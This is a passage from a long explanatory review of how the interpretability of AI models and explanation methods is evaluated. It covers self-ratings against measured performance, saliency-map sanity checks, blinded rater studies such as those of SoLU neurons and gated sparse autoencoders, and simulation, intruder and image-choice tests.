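People who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the lists, but they overruled the AI's mistakes more often with the example meals. After every question, they also rated how well they understood the AI's recommendation, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The 15-point difference in catching mistakes therefore didn't show up in preferences or self-rated understanding. It also didn't show up in how accurately people predicted the AI, so researchers can't simply replace ratings with any convenient test.

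Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. In another comparison, ratings and performance agreed. People with either kind of explanation rated their understanding slightly higher than people who saw only the AI's recommendations (3.84 against 3.67) and made more correct decisions (74 percent against 68). But the ratings did not show which kind of explanation helped people catch mistakes.

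### Convincing pictures of an untrained network

People in all these experiments could have been more careful, but some explanations look right for reasons that no amount of care would reveal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce saliency maps like those in the muscle disease study. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change substantially.

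Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. GradCAM passed the test, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several layers, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

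The arithmetic of one of these methods shows how this happens. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, $x_i$, by the gradient of the network's output $S$ for that pixel:

$$m_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Take an invented image of four pixels, with a black background and a white object.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Map, trained | Map, random |
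|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (object) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 (object) | 1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

The background is zero in both maps because its brightness is zero, whatever the network does. If the display shows only the size of each value, both maps highlight exactly the object, and a rater who knows that the object is what matters will find both convincing. But the maps differ in whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, which is the part that depends on the network.

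A map can look more plausible without being more faithful to the model, because the method copies the map's shape from the image and the rater then compares the map with that same image. The five stars that Han and colleagues gave to language models suggest that fluent text can have the same advantage.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), disputes how much a failed check proves by showing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps of the trained and random networks may both highlight it even if the method is sound. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, so its failure in the original test may be weaker evidence against the method in general than Adebayo and colleagues concluded. This still doesn't justify relying on visual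 inspection, since nobody could have settled the question by looking at the maps.

Passing the check also proves less than it may seem to. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) proposes an image classifier intended to be interpretable and applies the check to the classifier's own maps. The maps changed considerably after randomization, which the paper takes as a sign that they show which parts of the image the model really uses. Running such a check on one's own design is good practice, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters, and they could still mark the wrong region. Passing also doesn't guarantee that people can use the maps. GradCAM passed, yet participants in the bird study still accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions that came with its heat-maps.

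### When a rating is the right measure

Designers sometimes want to measure satisfaction. If a film service adds explanations to make customers comfortable with its recommendations, it can test them directly by asking customers how they feel. Satisfaction may also affect whether people look at explanations at all, and even an accurate explanation doesn't help people who ignore it. But it is a problem when a paper uses the same answers to claim that people understand the model.

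In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish users' satisfaction with explanations from their understanding of the system. They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and treat it as a judgement people make after using the explanations. They based their questionnaire on a review of psychological research, which suggested qualities such as understandability, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness.

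They checked the questions with a content validity ratio. A panel of $N$ judges decides whether each question is essential to the concept, and if $n_e$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

If nine of twelve judges call a question essential, the ratio is 0.5. If only six do, the ratio is 0 and the question may be removed. The ratio measures content validity, so a high value shows that the questions suit the concept of satisfaction, but not that satisfied people perform better.

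Published questionnaires are not always thoroughly validated. The System Causability Scale, for example, uses ten questions to measure the quality of explanations. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) reviews existing questionnaires and notes that researchers had validated this one only in a small medical pilot study.

Some ratings also correlate with performance. In the Social Security study, people who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who perceived the explanations as more powerful (−0.32). Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings account for about 15 and 10 percent of the variation in errors, respectively. Satisfaction with the assistant accounts for less than 1 percent.

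Those correlations may have arisen because participants saw their errors after every answer, before they filled in the questionnaire. It included the statement "The practice section prepared me well for the test section," and anyone who had just done badly had a good reason to disagree. The ratings may therefore have reflected people's knowledge of their results more than the quality of the explanations. The drop from 3.8 to 3.5 in the bird study fits this reading. Feedback can make a rating more accurate, but if it requires a performance test, the researcher already has the test result, which is more informative than the rating.

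Expertise gives authors a better argument for rating their own work, but the studies that support it looked at a different kind of expertise. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, and in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, experienced data scientists were less easily fooled by the manipulated charts. These experts knew the subject of the predictions or had long practice in questioning other people's models, so they could notice when an explanation conflicted with the facts. An architecture's designers know it better than anyone, but they have that knowledge before they see any explanation, so they can't easily tell how much of their understanding comes from the explanation.

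Hoffman and colleagues anticipated this problem. Besides the questionnaire for users, they offer a checklist researchers can use to judge whether an explanation has the properties of a good one. They write that in a proper experiment, the people who complete the checklist should not be those who created the system.

The ratings that tracked performance came from people who had used the explanations in a task, and the researchers had measured how well they did. The GAM and SHAP ratings also came from separate groups who answered the same questions, so the researchers could check whether people read the higher-rated tool more accurately. When an architecture's author simply rates it 4 out of 5, there is no task, comparison group or record of mistakes to check the rating against. The rating might still be correct, but readers can't tell from the paper.

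## What changes when raters do not know which architecture they are judging?

Authors can overrate their own architecture without being dishonest. For example, a designer might spend a year on a network with learned curves, then score it for interpretability beside a standard network. After seeing thousands of these curves, the designer would recognize shapes that would puzzle a newcomer. They built the network because they expected it to be clear, so they would give an odd-looking curve the benefit of the doubt. They would pick the curves that are easiest to explain for the paper. They would also define the ratings after seeing the results, with a 4 meaning "a person can plot every learned curve", a definition the standard network could never meet. And because they have less practice with the standard network, they would give up on its neurons sooner.

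Hiding which architecture an item came from solves only some of these problems.

| Source of inflation | What blinding does | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the new design to be clear | Removes it, unless raters can guess the source | Raters with no stake in the result |
| Knowing the new design well | Leaves most of it, because practised eyes still find its patterns faster | Raters from outside the team |
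| Choosing clear examples | Nothing | Drawing items at random from both architectures |
| Writing anchors after seeing results | Nothing | Fixing the anchors before anyone looks |
| Knowing the baseline less well | Stops raters from knowingly giving it less effort, but not from lacking practice | Equal time and training for both |

Blinding also requires an item that raters can judge without its label. Raters must see a design to score it, and anyone who knows the field will recognize a KAN from its formula. Blinding works better for the output of trained models, such as explanations or examples of inputs that activate a unit. A blinded comparison of two architectures therefore usually compares their units or explanations, and provides less information about each design as a whole.

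### How much the bias matters in medicine

Some clinical trials have measured this bias directly by having two sets of assessors score the same outcome on the same scale, when only one set knew who had received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) collected such trials, and sixteen of them, with 2,854 patients, had enough data for the main analysis. The scales covered problems such as facial wrinkles, panic disorder and Parkinson's disease, and in 13 of the trials the scores depended heavily on the assessor's judgement.

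Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Assessors who knew the treatment found a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.40. Knowing the treatment therefore exaggerated the benefit by about 68 percent, though the interval is very wide, from 14 to 230 percent.

The largest gap came from a trial of two wrinkle fillers. Three blinded investigators rating photographs found a benefit of 0.47, while the investigators who had treated the patients and examined them in person found 1.57. Photographs may show wrinkles differently, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. The scale's reported intraclass correlation was as high as 0.87, which shows that good agreement between raters doesn't protect against bias.

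Other reviews give a more mixed picture. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) examined 47 studies and concluded that trials without blinded assessors probably overestimate benefits modestly. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) found no average difference between trials with and without blinding, but still recommends blinding as a safeguard. In animal research, *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* found almost no average effect of blinding across 7,140 comparisons, and a small effect of 0.06 standard deviations on behavioural scores.

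The type of outcome may explain some of this disagreement. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, blinding assessors made a negligible difference when researchers analysed objective and subjective outcomes together, but a clear difference for subjective outcomes alone. Most of these reviews also compare trials that blinded assessors with trials that did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. Their result is more relevant here because interpretability ratings are highly subjective.

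The direction of the bias probably carries over to architectures, but its size is unknown, so it wouldn't make sense to subtract 0.23 standard deviations from every self-rating. A single rating of 4 out of 5 also has no standard deviation. The trials assigned patients to treatments at random, so the 0.23 doesn't include the effect of choosing flattering examples. It is also an average over assessors with very different attitudes. In six of the sixteen trials, assessors who knew the treatment were no more favourable than blinded ones, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors overcompensate. They expect a larger bias among assessors who clearly favour one result, as an architecture's designer probably does. But the bias could also be smaller for architectures, because a strict rule for rating a neuron may leave less room for judgement than a wrinkle scale.

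The bias matters most when the true difference is small. A bias of 0.23 would exaggerate a true difference of 0.8 by 29 percent but would more than double a difference of 0.2.

### Neurons with and without SoLU

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used blinded ratings to test an architecture that they had designed to be easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from the problem that many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. They replaced the standard activation function, which is the fixed curve that a layer applies to its neurons' values, with a softmax linear unit (SoLU):

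$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each value by its share, so 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 2, 0, 2 and 0. Elhage and colleagues hoped that suppressing weak values would encourage the network to give each concept its own neuron. SoLU alone made models perform like standard models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's values, restored the performance.

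They then compared SoLU models with standard models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers:

1. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, or 600 in total.
2. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text passages that activated it strongly, with the activity highlighted in shades of red. The neurons came in random order, and the rater didn't know which model they came from.
3. The rater spent one or two minutes looking for a rule, such as "the word 'apple'" or "any phrase relating to music".
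4. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

In models with up to 40 layers, raters marked about 35 percent of the standard neurons and 60 percent of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. If we pool the four model sizes and treat every neuron as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the gain is 16 to 34 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

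At 64 layers, the result was 33 percent for the standard model and 42 percent for SoLU. With only 60 neurons from each model, the interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the standard model to 26 in favour of SoLU. This sample alone can't show whether the benefit disappeared in the largest model or stayed about the same.

Elhage and colleagues also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization step but not SoLU. Its score was about halfway between the other two. The new activation function may therefore account for only part of the improvement, which a score for the finished architecture alone would not have shown.

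All three raters had co-written the paper. One had built and trained the SoLU models, and another had helped manage the project. Blinding made it harder for them to favour their own design, but they may sometimes have recognized it. One rater marked only about 20 percent of the standard neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40 percent for the other two, while all three marked about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. When they discussed the results afterwards, this rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activity. This suggests that standard neurons had more faint, stray highlights, which a rater familiar with SoLU might have used to guess the source.

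A more serious problem is that raters saw mainly the strongest activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several otherwise. They no longer consider the measure a good guide for experiments that aim to give each neuron a single meaning.

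SoLU is especially likely to look good on such a test. It suppresses weak values, but the normalization step can amplify them again, and the raters' highlights were taken before that step. To examine this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". When the neuron was weakly active, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before it. This check was informal and unblinded, and Elhage and colleagues warn that it might be biased. But if the result holds, SoLU made some features clearer partly by hiding others. Even perfectly blinded raters would have missed this, because they weren't shown the values after normalization.

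*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) addressed this weakness by examining the full range of activity instead of only the strongest examples. A blinded rater scored the features from a sparse autoencoder much higher than the neurons of the same model.

### Gated and standard sparse autoencoders

Blinded raters can also fail to find the advantage that a designer might hope for. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a new architecture for sparse autoencoders. In a standard one, a penalty during training keeps most features inactive, but it also makes the active ones too weak. If a feature should have a strength of 1, training with a penalty of the same weight as the error minimizes

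$$(1-f)^2+f$$

and the best value of $f$ is only 0.5. A gated autoencoder makes separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the decision about whether it is active. In typical settings, it needed about half as many active features to reproduce the language model's activity equally well.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded rating study because having fewer active features doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Half the features came from gated autoencoders and half from standard ones. The raters saw them in random order, without knowing the autoencoder type or the layer. Because of a technical problem, they rated one group of Gemma features separately and knew which part of the model it came from, but still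 not the autoencoder type. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, then chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for whether it was interpretable.

The analysis paired each gated feature with a standard feature from the same layer and part of the same model, rated by the same person. A strict rater lowers both scores in a pair, so strictness largely cancels out. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, which treats the step from "No" to "Maybe" as equal to the step from "Maybe" to "Yes".

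| Features compared | Pairs | Mean advantage of gated features | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 |
| Outputs of feed-forward layers | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Outputs of attention layers | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream (the model's running total) | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

An advantage of 0.13 means the gated features gained about 22 steps overall across 171 pairs. If gated features were no clearer than standard ones, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6 percent of the time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable in interpretability, but couldn't definitively call them better.

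That conclusion fits the data well, because the interval makes a noticeable disadvantage unlikely and leaves room for a modest advantage. If the true advantage is 0.13, a study would need roughly 390 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with the same kind of test. An author who simply rated the gated design 4 and the standard one 3 would have claimed a difference that 342 blinded ratings did not establish.

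The result for feed-forward layers is much stronger (p = 0.003). Testing three parts of the model makes a striking result more likely by chance, but the p-value is still below 0.01 after tripling it to correct for this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested for differences between layers and raters, so a new blinded study of feed-forward layers would be more convincing than this subgroup.

The paper describes the raters as experts but doesn't list them. Its acknowledgements thank a colleague for helping to label features, so at least some of the raters probably worked with the authors. Such raters would be good at interpreting features, but their ratings may not reflect what an outsider would understand. The division of labour was better than in the SoLU study, because the person who designed and analysed the ratings hadn't developed the architecture.

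### Four people and two language models

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) reports a blinded study that used a scale much closer to the usual 1–5 rating. It compared three ways of producing pictures that show what activates a feature in the image model DINOv3. All three were applied to the same network, so the study compared explanation methods instead of architectures. MACO adjusts an image's pixels until the feature responds strongly. DiffExplainer adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. EnergyDPS, the new method, uses the feature's activity to steer an image generator.

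For each of 100 randomly chosen features and each method, raters saw a grid of four pictures without the method's name or the feature's number. They described what the pictures had in common and scored them from 1 to 4:

- 1: there is no visible shared concept, or the pictures are too unclear.
- 2: there is a weak or vague hint of a shared concept.
- 3: the concept is reasonably visible and has useful visual evidence.
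- 4: the concept is very clear and has strong support from informative pictures.

Four people and two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, used the same scale.

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
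| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the size of its lead is much less certain. Person 1 put it 0.13 points ahead of MACO, while Person 3 put it 2.55 points ahead and gave almost every MACO grid the lowest score. Zhou and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals.

The order of the other two methods is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report overall human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the plain averages of the four people's scores are 2.02 and 1.79. Unequal numbers of ratings per person might explain the discrepancy. EnergyDPS leads by either calculation.

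Some of EnergyDPS's lead may come from better-looking pictures, an advantage that hiding the method's name doesn't remove. The anchors combine two qualities, a clear shared concept and informative images, and EnergyDPS is designed to keep its pictures close to natural photographs. Zhou and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adjusting the methods so that their pictures activated the features about equally strongly. But they acknowledge that a preference for natural images could miss unnatural patterns that affect the model.

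### When raters can guess the source

The pictures could also have revealed which method produced them, because MACO often leaves fine, repetitive patterns that a person familiar with such methods would recognize. The same problem occurs in medical trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors had discovered the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material of a new implant.

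Researchers can make the architecture harder to guess by giving all items the same layout, colours and length, but they shouldn't remove differences that affect understanding. If one architecture produces shorter explanations, padding them would change what people are supposed to rate.

Researchers can also ask raters to guess which architecture produced each item. With equal numbers from two architectures, random guesses would be right about half the time. A much higher success rate is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the blinding failed, because raters may have correctly assumed that the clearer items came from the new design. Asking raters the reason for each guess can help. An answer like "this one was easier to understand" is less worrying than "only our model produces these patterns".

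A paper should explain how it hid the architecture from raters, because the word "blinded" alone gives readers little to check. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they had maintained it.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues needed 1–5 ratings of how subjective each trial's outcome was, and knowing the trial's results could have influenced those ratings. Two people therefore scored the trials independently, using copies with the comparisons between blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out. Researchers who compare architectures could similarly hide accuracy figures and model names from their raters.

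### Clear units in an unclear network

Even a perfectly blinded study of units measures only the share of them that people can interpret. Suppose raters can explain 60 percent of the neurons in a network of 1,000 and 70 percent in a network of 100,000. The larger network scores higher, but it has 30,000 unexplained neurons, while the smaller one has 400.

As with the KAN's curves, explaining every part isn't enough. Elhage and colleagues note that even if people interpreted all the millions of neurons in a large language model, they would still have to organize or summarize the descriptions to explain the model's overall behaviour.

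A clear unit may also have little effect on what the model does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that their evaluations didn't test whether the features were causally meaningful steps in the model's computation. A feature could be active whenever a text mentions music and receive a "Yes" from every rater, but have no effect on the next word the model writes.

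## What can people be asked to do instead of giving a rating?

Researchers can give people a task that requires some understanding of the model, then compare their answers with what the model does. Unlike opinions about whether a unit is clear or an explanation is convincing, these answers can be marked right or wrong. The task also has a chance level, the score people would get by guessing.

| Test | What the person does | Chance level | What it suits |
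|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for a new input | 50% with two equally common outputs | A trained model, or its explanations |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the output after a change to an input | 50% if half the changes alter the output | The explanation of one prediction |
| Intruder test | Picks the item that doesn't belong | 20% with five items | A unit |
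| Image choice | Picks which of two images activates a unit | 50% | A unit |
| Finding an error | Spots a fault that the researchers planted | The rate of false alarms | A trained model and the tools for inspecting it |
| Real decision | Decides a case with the model's help | None; the baseline is the same help without the explanation | The whole system in use |

All six tests need a trained model, so none of them can be used on a design that exists only on paper. To compare two architectures, researchers have to train at least one model from each, and ideally several, because the result for a single model may reflect its training more than its design.

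### Predicting the model's output

Suppose a model approves half of a set of loan applications and rejects the rest. One group of people studies some applications with the model's decisions, then predicts its decisions on new ones and gets 62 percent right. A similar group studies the same applications with an explanation beside each decision, and gets 71 percent right on the same new ones. The explanations improved accuracy by 9 percentage points.

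The 71 percent is 21 points better than guessing, but comparison with the first group shows that the explanation adds only 9 of those points. People get the other 12 without any explanation, because they know that large debts make a rejection likely and they have seen some of the model's decisions.

The gain and the final score can also favour different architectures. Suppose that explanations of a second architecture's model raise people's accuracy from 75 to 77 percent. The gain is only 2 points, compared with 9 for the first model, but people end up predicting the second model more accurately, at 77 percent compared with 71. An author who claims that the explanations are useful should report the gains, and one who claims that people can anticipate the model should report the final scores, because a single interpretability score per architecture can't support both claims.

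An explanation can also leak the answer. LIME, a widely used method, estimates how much each part of an input raised or lowered a prediction, and its display includes the predicted probability. Anyone who reads "probability of rejection: 0.93" can predict the output without understanding the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) lists three earlier studies in which people had to predict the output for the same cases that had been explained to them. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others.

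That remedy does not prevent every leak. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people, but the leak they found would help a person too. They replaced the names of a classifier's categories with labels such as "Class_0", so that nobody could succeed just by knowing the subject. Then they added a fake explanation method that only linked each label to its real name, such as "surgeon". It outscored every genuine method in that comparison, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

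People can also predict a model's output by knowing the correct answer. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, somebody who ignores the model and answers correctly will match it 90 percent of the time. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so that always giving the correct answer scores 50 percent. Prior knowledge can still help, though. On several balanced datasets, the language models that Poché and colleagues tested matched more than 70 percent of a classifier's outputs after seeing only the task description and the category names, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from such shared tendencies by including a condition without explanations.

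### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered input. The test suits explanations of single predictions, because a good explanation of why the model gave an answer should help people work out what would change that answer.

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of simulation with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. There were five explanation methods:

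- LIME weights the parts of the input.
- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction.
- Prototype shows a similar known case.
- Decision Boundary shows a small set of edits that would flip the prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made their predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they also answered once without explanations and once with them. They rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

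| Method | Gain, reviews | Gain, incomes | Gain, forward | Gain, counterfactual | Rating, reviews | Rating, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

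The gains are in percentage points. The first two columns split the answers by subject, and the next two split the same answers by test. Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. Composite had the second-highest rating for incomes, but its gain there was almost zero.

An explanation can help people predict a network's output on an altered review. In one example, the network judged "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given the positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which correctly suggested that the output would stay the same. After people saw LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six predictions were right, up from three of six. For another review, Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet", which the altered review no longer contained, so the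 rule was useless for predicting the new output.

The study is weak evidence that the other methods were useless. Most of its estimates are uncertain by 8 to 13 points in either direction, enough to hide a gain like the 9 points in the loan example. It is not strong evidence for the two successes either, because 20 comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance if no method worked. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but everyone took the round without explanations first. In the forward test, seeing the same 16 examples a second time might have helped by itself. They could have measured that effect with a group that saw the examples twice without explanations.

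Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted success. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes. As they acknowledge, these ranges allow for a modest link. Their networks were small even for 2020, so the gains reflect an early generation of methods. The design, with its separate test cases, balanced outputs and measured baseline, is still a good model for a simulation test.

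### Spotting the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test for topic models, which are statistical programs that find themes in a collection of documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers usually compared these models by statistical fit, which is the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it hasn't seen, and assumed that the topics made sense to people.

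Chang and colleagues showed people a topic's five most probable words mixed with one intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked them to pick out the intruder. Most people immediately find it in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the five real words have nothing in common, people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. A second task showed the title and opening lines of a document with four topics, three of which the model had assigned to it. People had to pick out the fourth, which they would do 25 percent of the time by guessing.

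"Reading Tea Leaves" tested three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 encyclopedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together, usually had the best statistical fit but did worst when people looked for intruders, the items that didn't belong. Models with better fit tended to have less coherent topics. In one topic of political words, seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

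The test may have been harder for the correlated topic model. Chang and colleagues point out that its intruders might have come from closely related topics, which would make them difficult to spot even if every topic was coherent. A fair comparison needs intruders that differ from the real items by about the same amount in every model. Even so, the finding showed that improving a model's statistical fit doesn't guarantee an improvement for human readers.

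Researchers now use the intruder test for features of neural networks. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people four text passages that activated a feature of a small language model and one intruder that didn't. People found the intruder 65 percent of the time across 56 features, compared with 20 percent by chance. For the strongest activations, they were right 78 percent of the time. They didn't have to describe the feature, so one with a recognizable pattern could pass even if the pattern was hard to name.

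Paulo and Belrose were themselves the participants in that study. This matters less than it would in a rating study, because an author can't make a wrong choice correct by being generous. But they had seen many such features, so newcomers might score lower.

A clear chance level also helps researchers set a pass mark. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the five-item test to features of a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It counts a feature as interpretable only if accuracy is at least 50 percent. If features had only needed to beat chance at the usual significance level, 61 of the 141 would have passed. With enough trials, a feature could meet that weaker standard with 30 percent accuracy, even though people would miss the intruder most of the time.

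### Choosing the image that activates a unit

In a common test for vision models, people see one set of images that strongly activate a unit and another set that barely activate it. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and choose the one they think strongly activates the unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides human answers for 767 units from nine models.

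Collecting those answers cost about $12,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the person with a calculation. A program that imitates human judgements of visual similarity compares a new image $q$ with each strong example and each weak example. If $s(q,E^+)$ and $s(q,E^-)$ are its average similarities to the two sets, then

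$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

measures how much better $q$ fits the strong set. The machine's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p=\sigma\big(c\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $q^+$ is the image that really activates the unit, $q^-$ is the other one, and $c$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Suppose $\Delta(q^+)=0.4$, $\Delta(q^-)=-0.1$ and $c=6$. Then $p=\sigma(3)\approx 0.95$. The unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

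In the first of two checks against people, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with existing human answers. Its correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. For units, no score could reach more than about 0.82, because the human figures contain random error.

They then used the machine score to predict which untested units people would find easy or hard. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave the choice task to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. This is much stronger support for the score than agreement with old data, since the new answers could have contradicted the prediction.

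Zimmermann and colleagues used the machine score to compare 835 vision models. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and much of the difference came from each model's least interpretable units. Models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. However, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses other computed measures, reports that less accurate convolutional networks usually look less interpretable. The relation between accuracy and interpretability may therefore depend on the measure or on the models compared.

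Another flaw of the choice task is that people can beat its nominal chance level of 50 percent without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task with two of the nine models but replaced the strong examples with images that activated the unit only moderately. These images give little information about what the unit responds to, so people should have had to guess. They were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Many probably chose by elimination. If all the weak examples show corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other image is the better choice, whatever the unit detects.

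In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline to ResNet-50's 23. The baselines alone make that difference uncertain by about 3 points either way, so it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable, but there is no longer a case that ResNet-50 is. The machine score comes from a simulation of the same task, including the weak examples, so elimination can raise it too.

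### Six vision models compared

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that give people no answer options to rule out. They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers, which are models that cut an image into patches and combine information across them. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and serve as a basis for many uses. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone.

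A sparse autoencoder split each model's final internal activity into features. To test comparable features across models, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to its classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw one artificial image and nine natural images that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps showing where in those images it is active.

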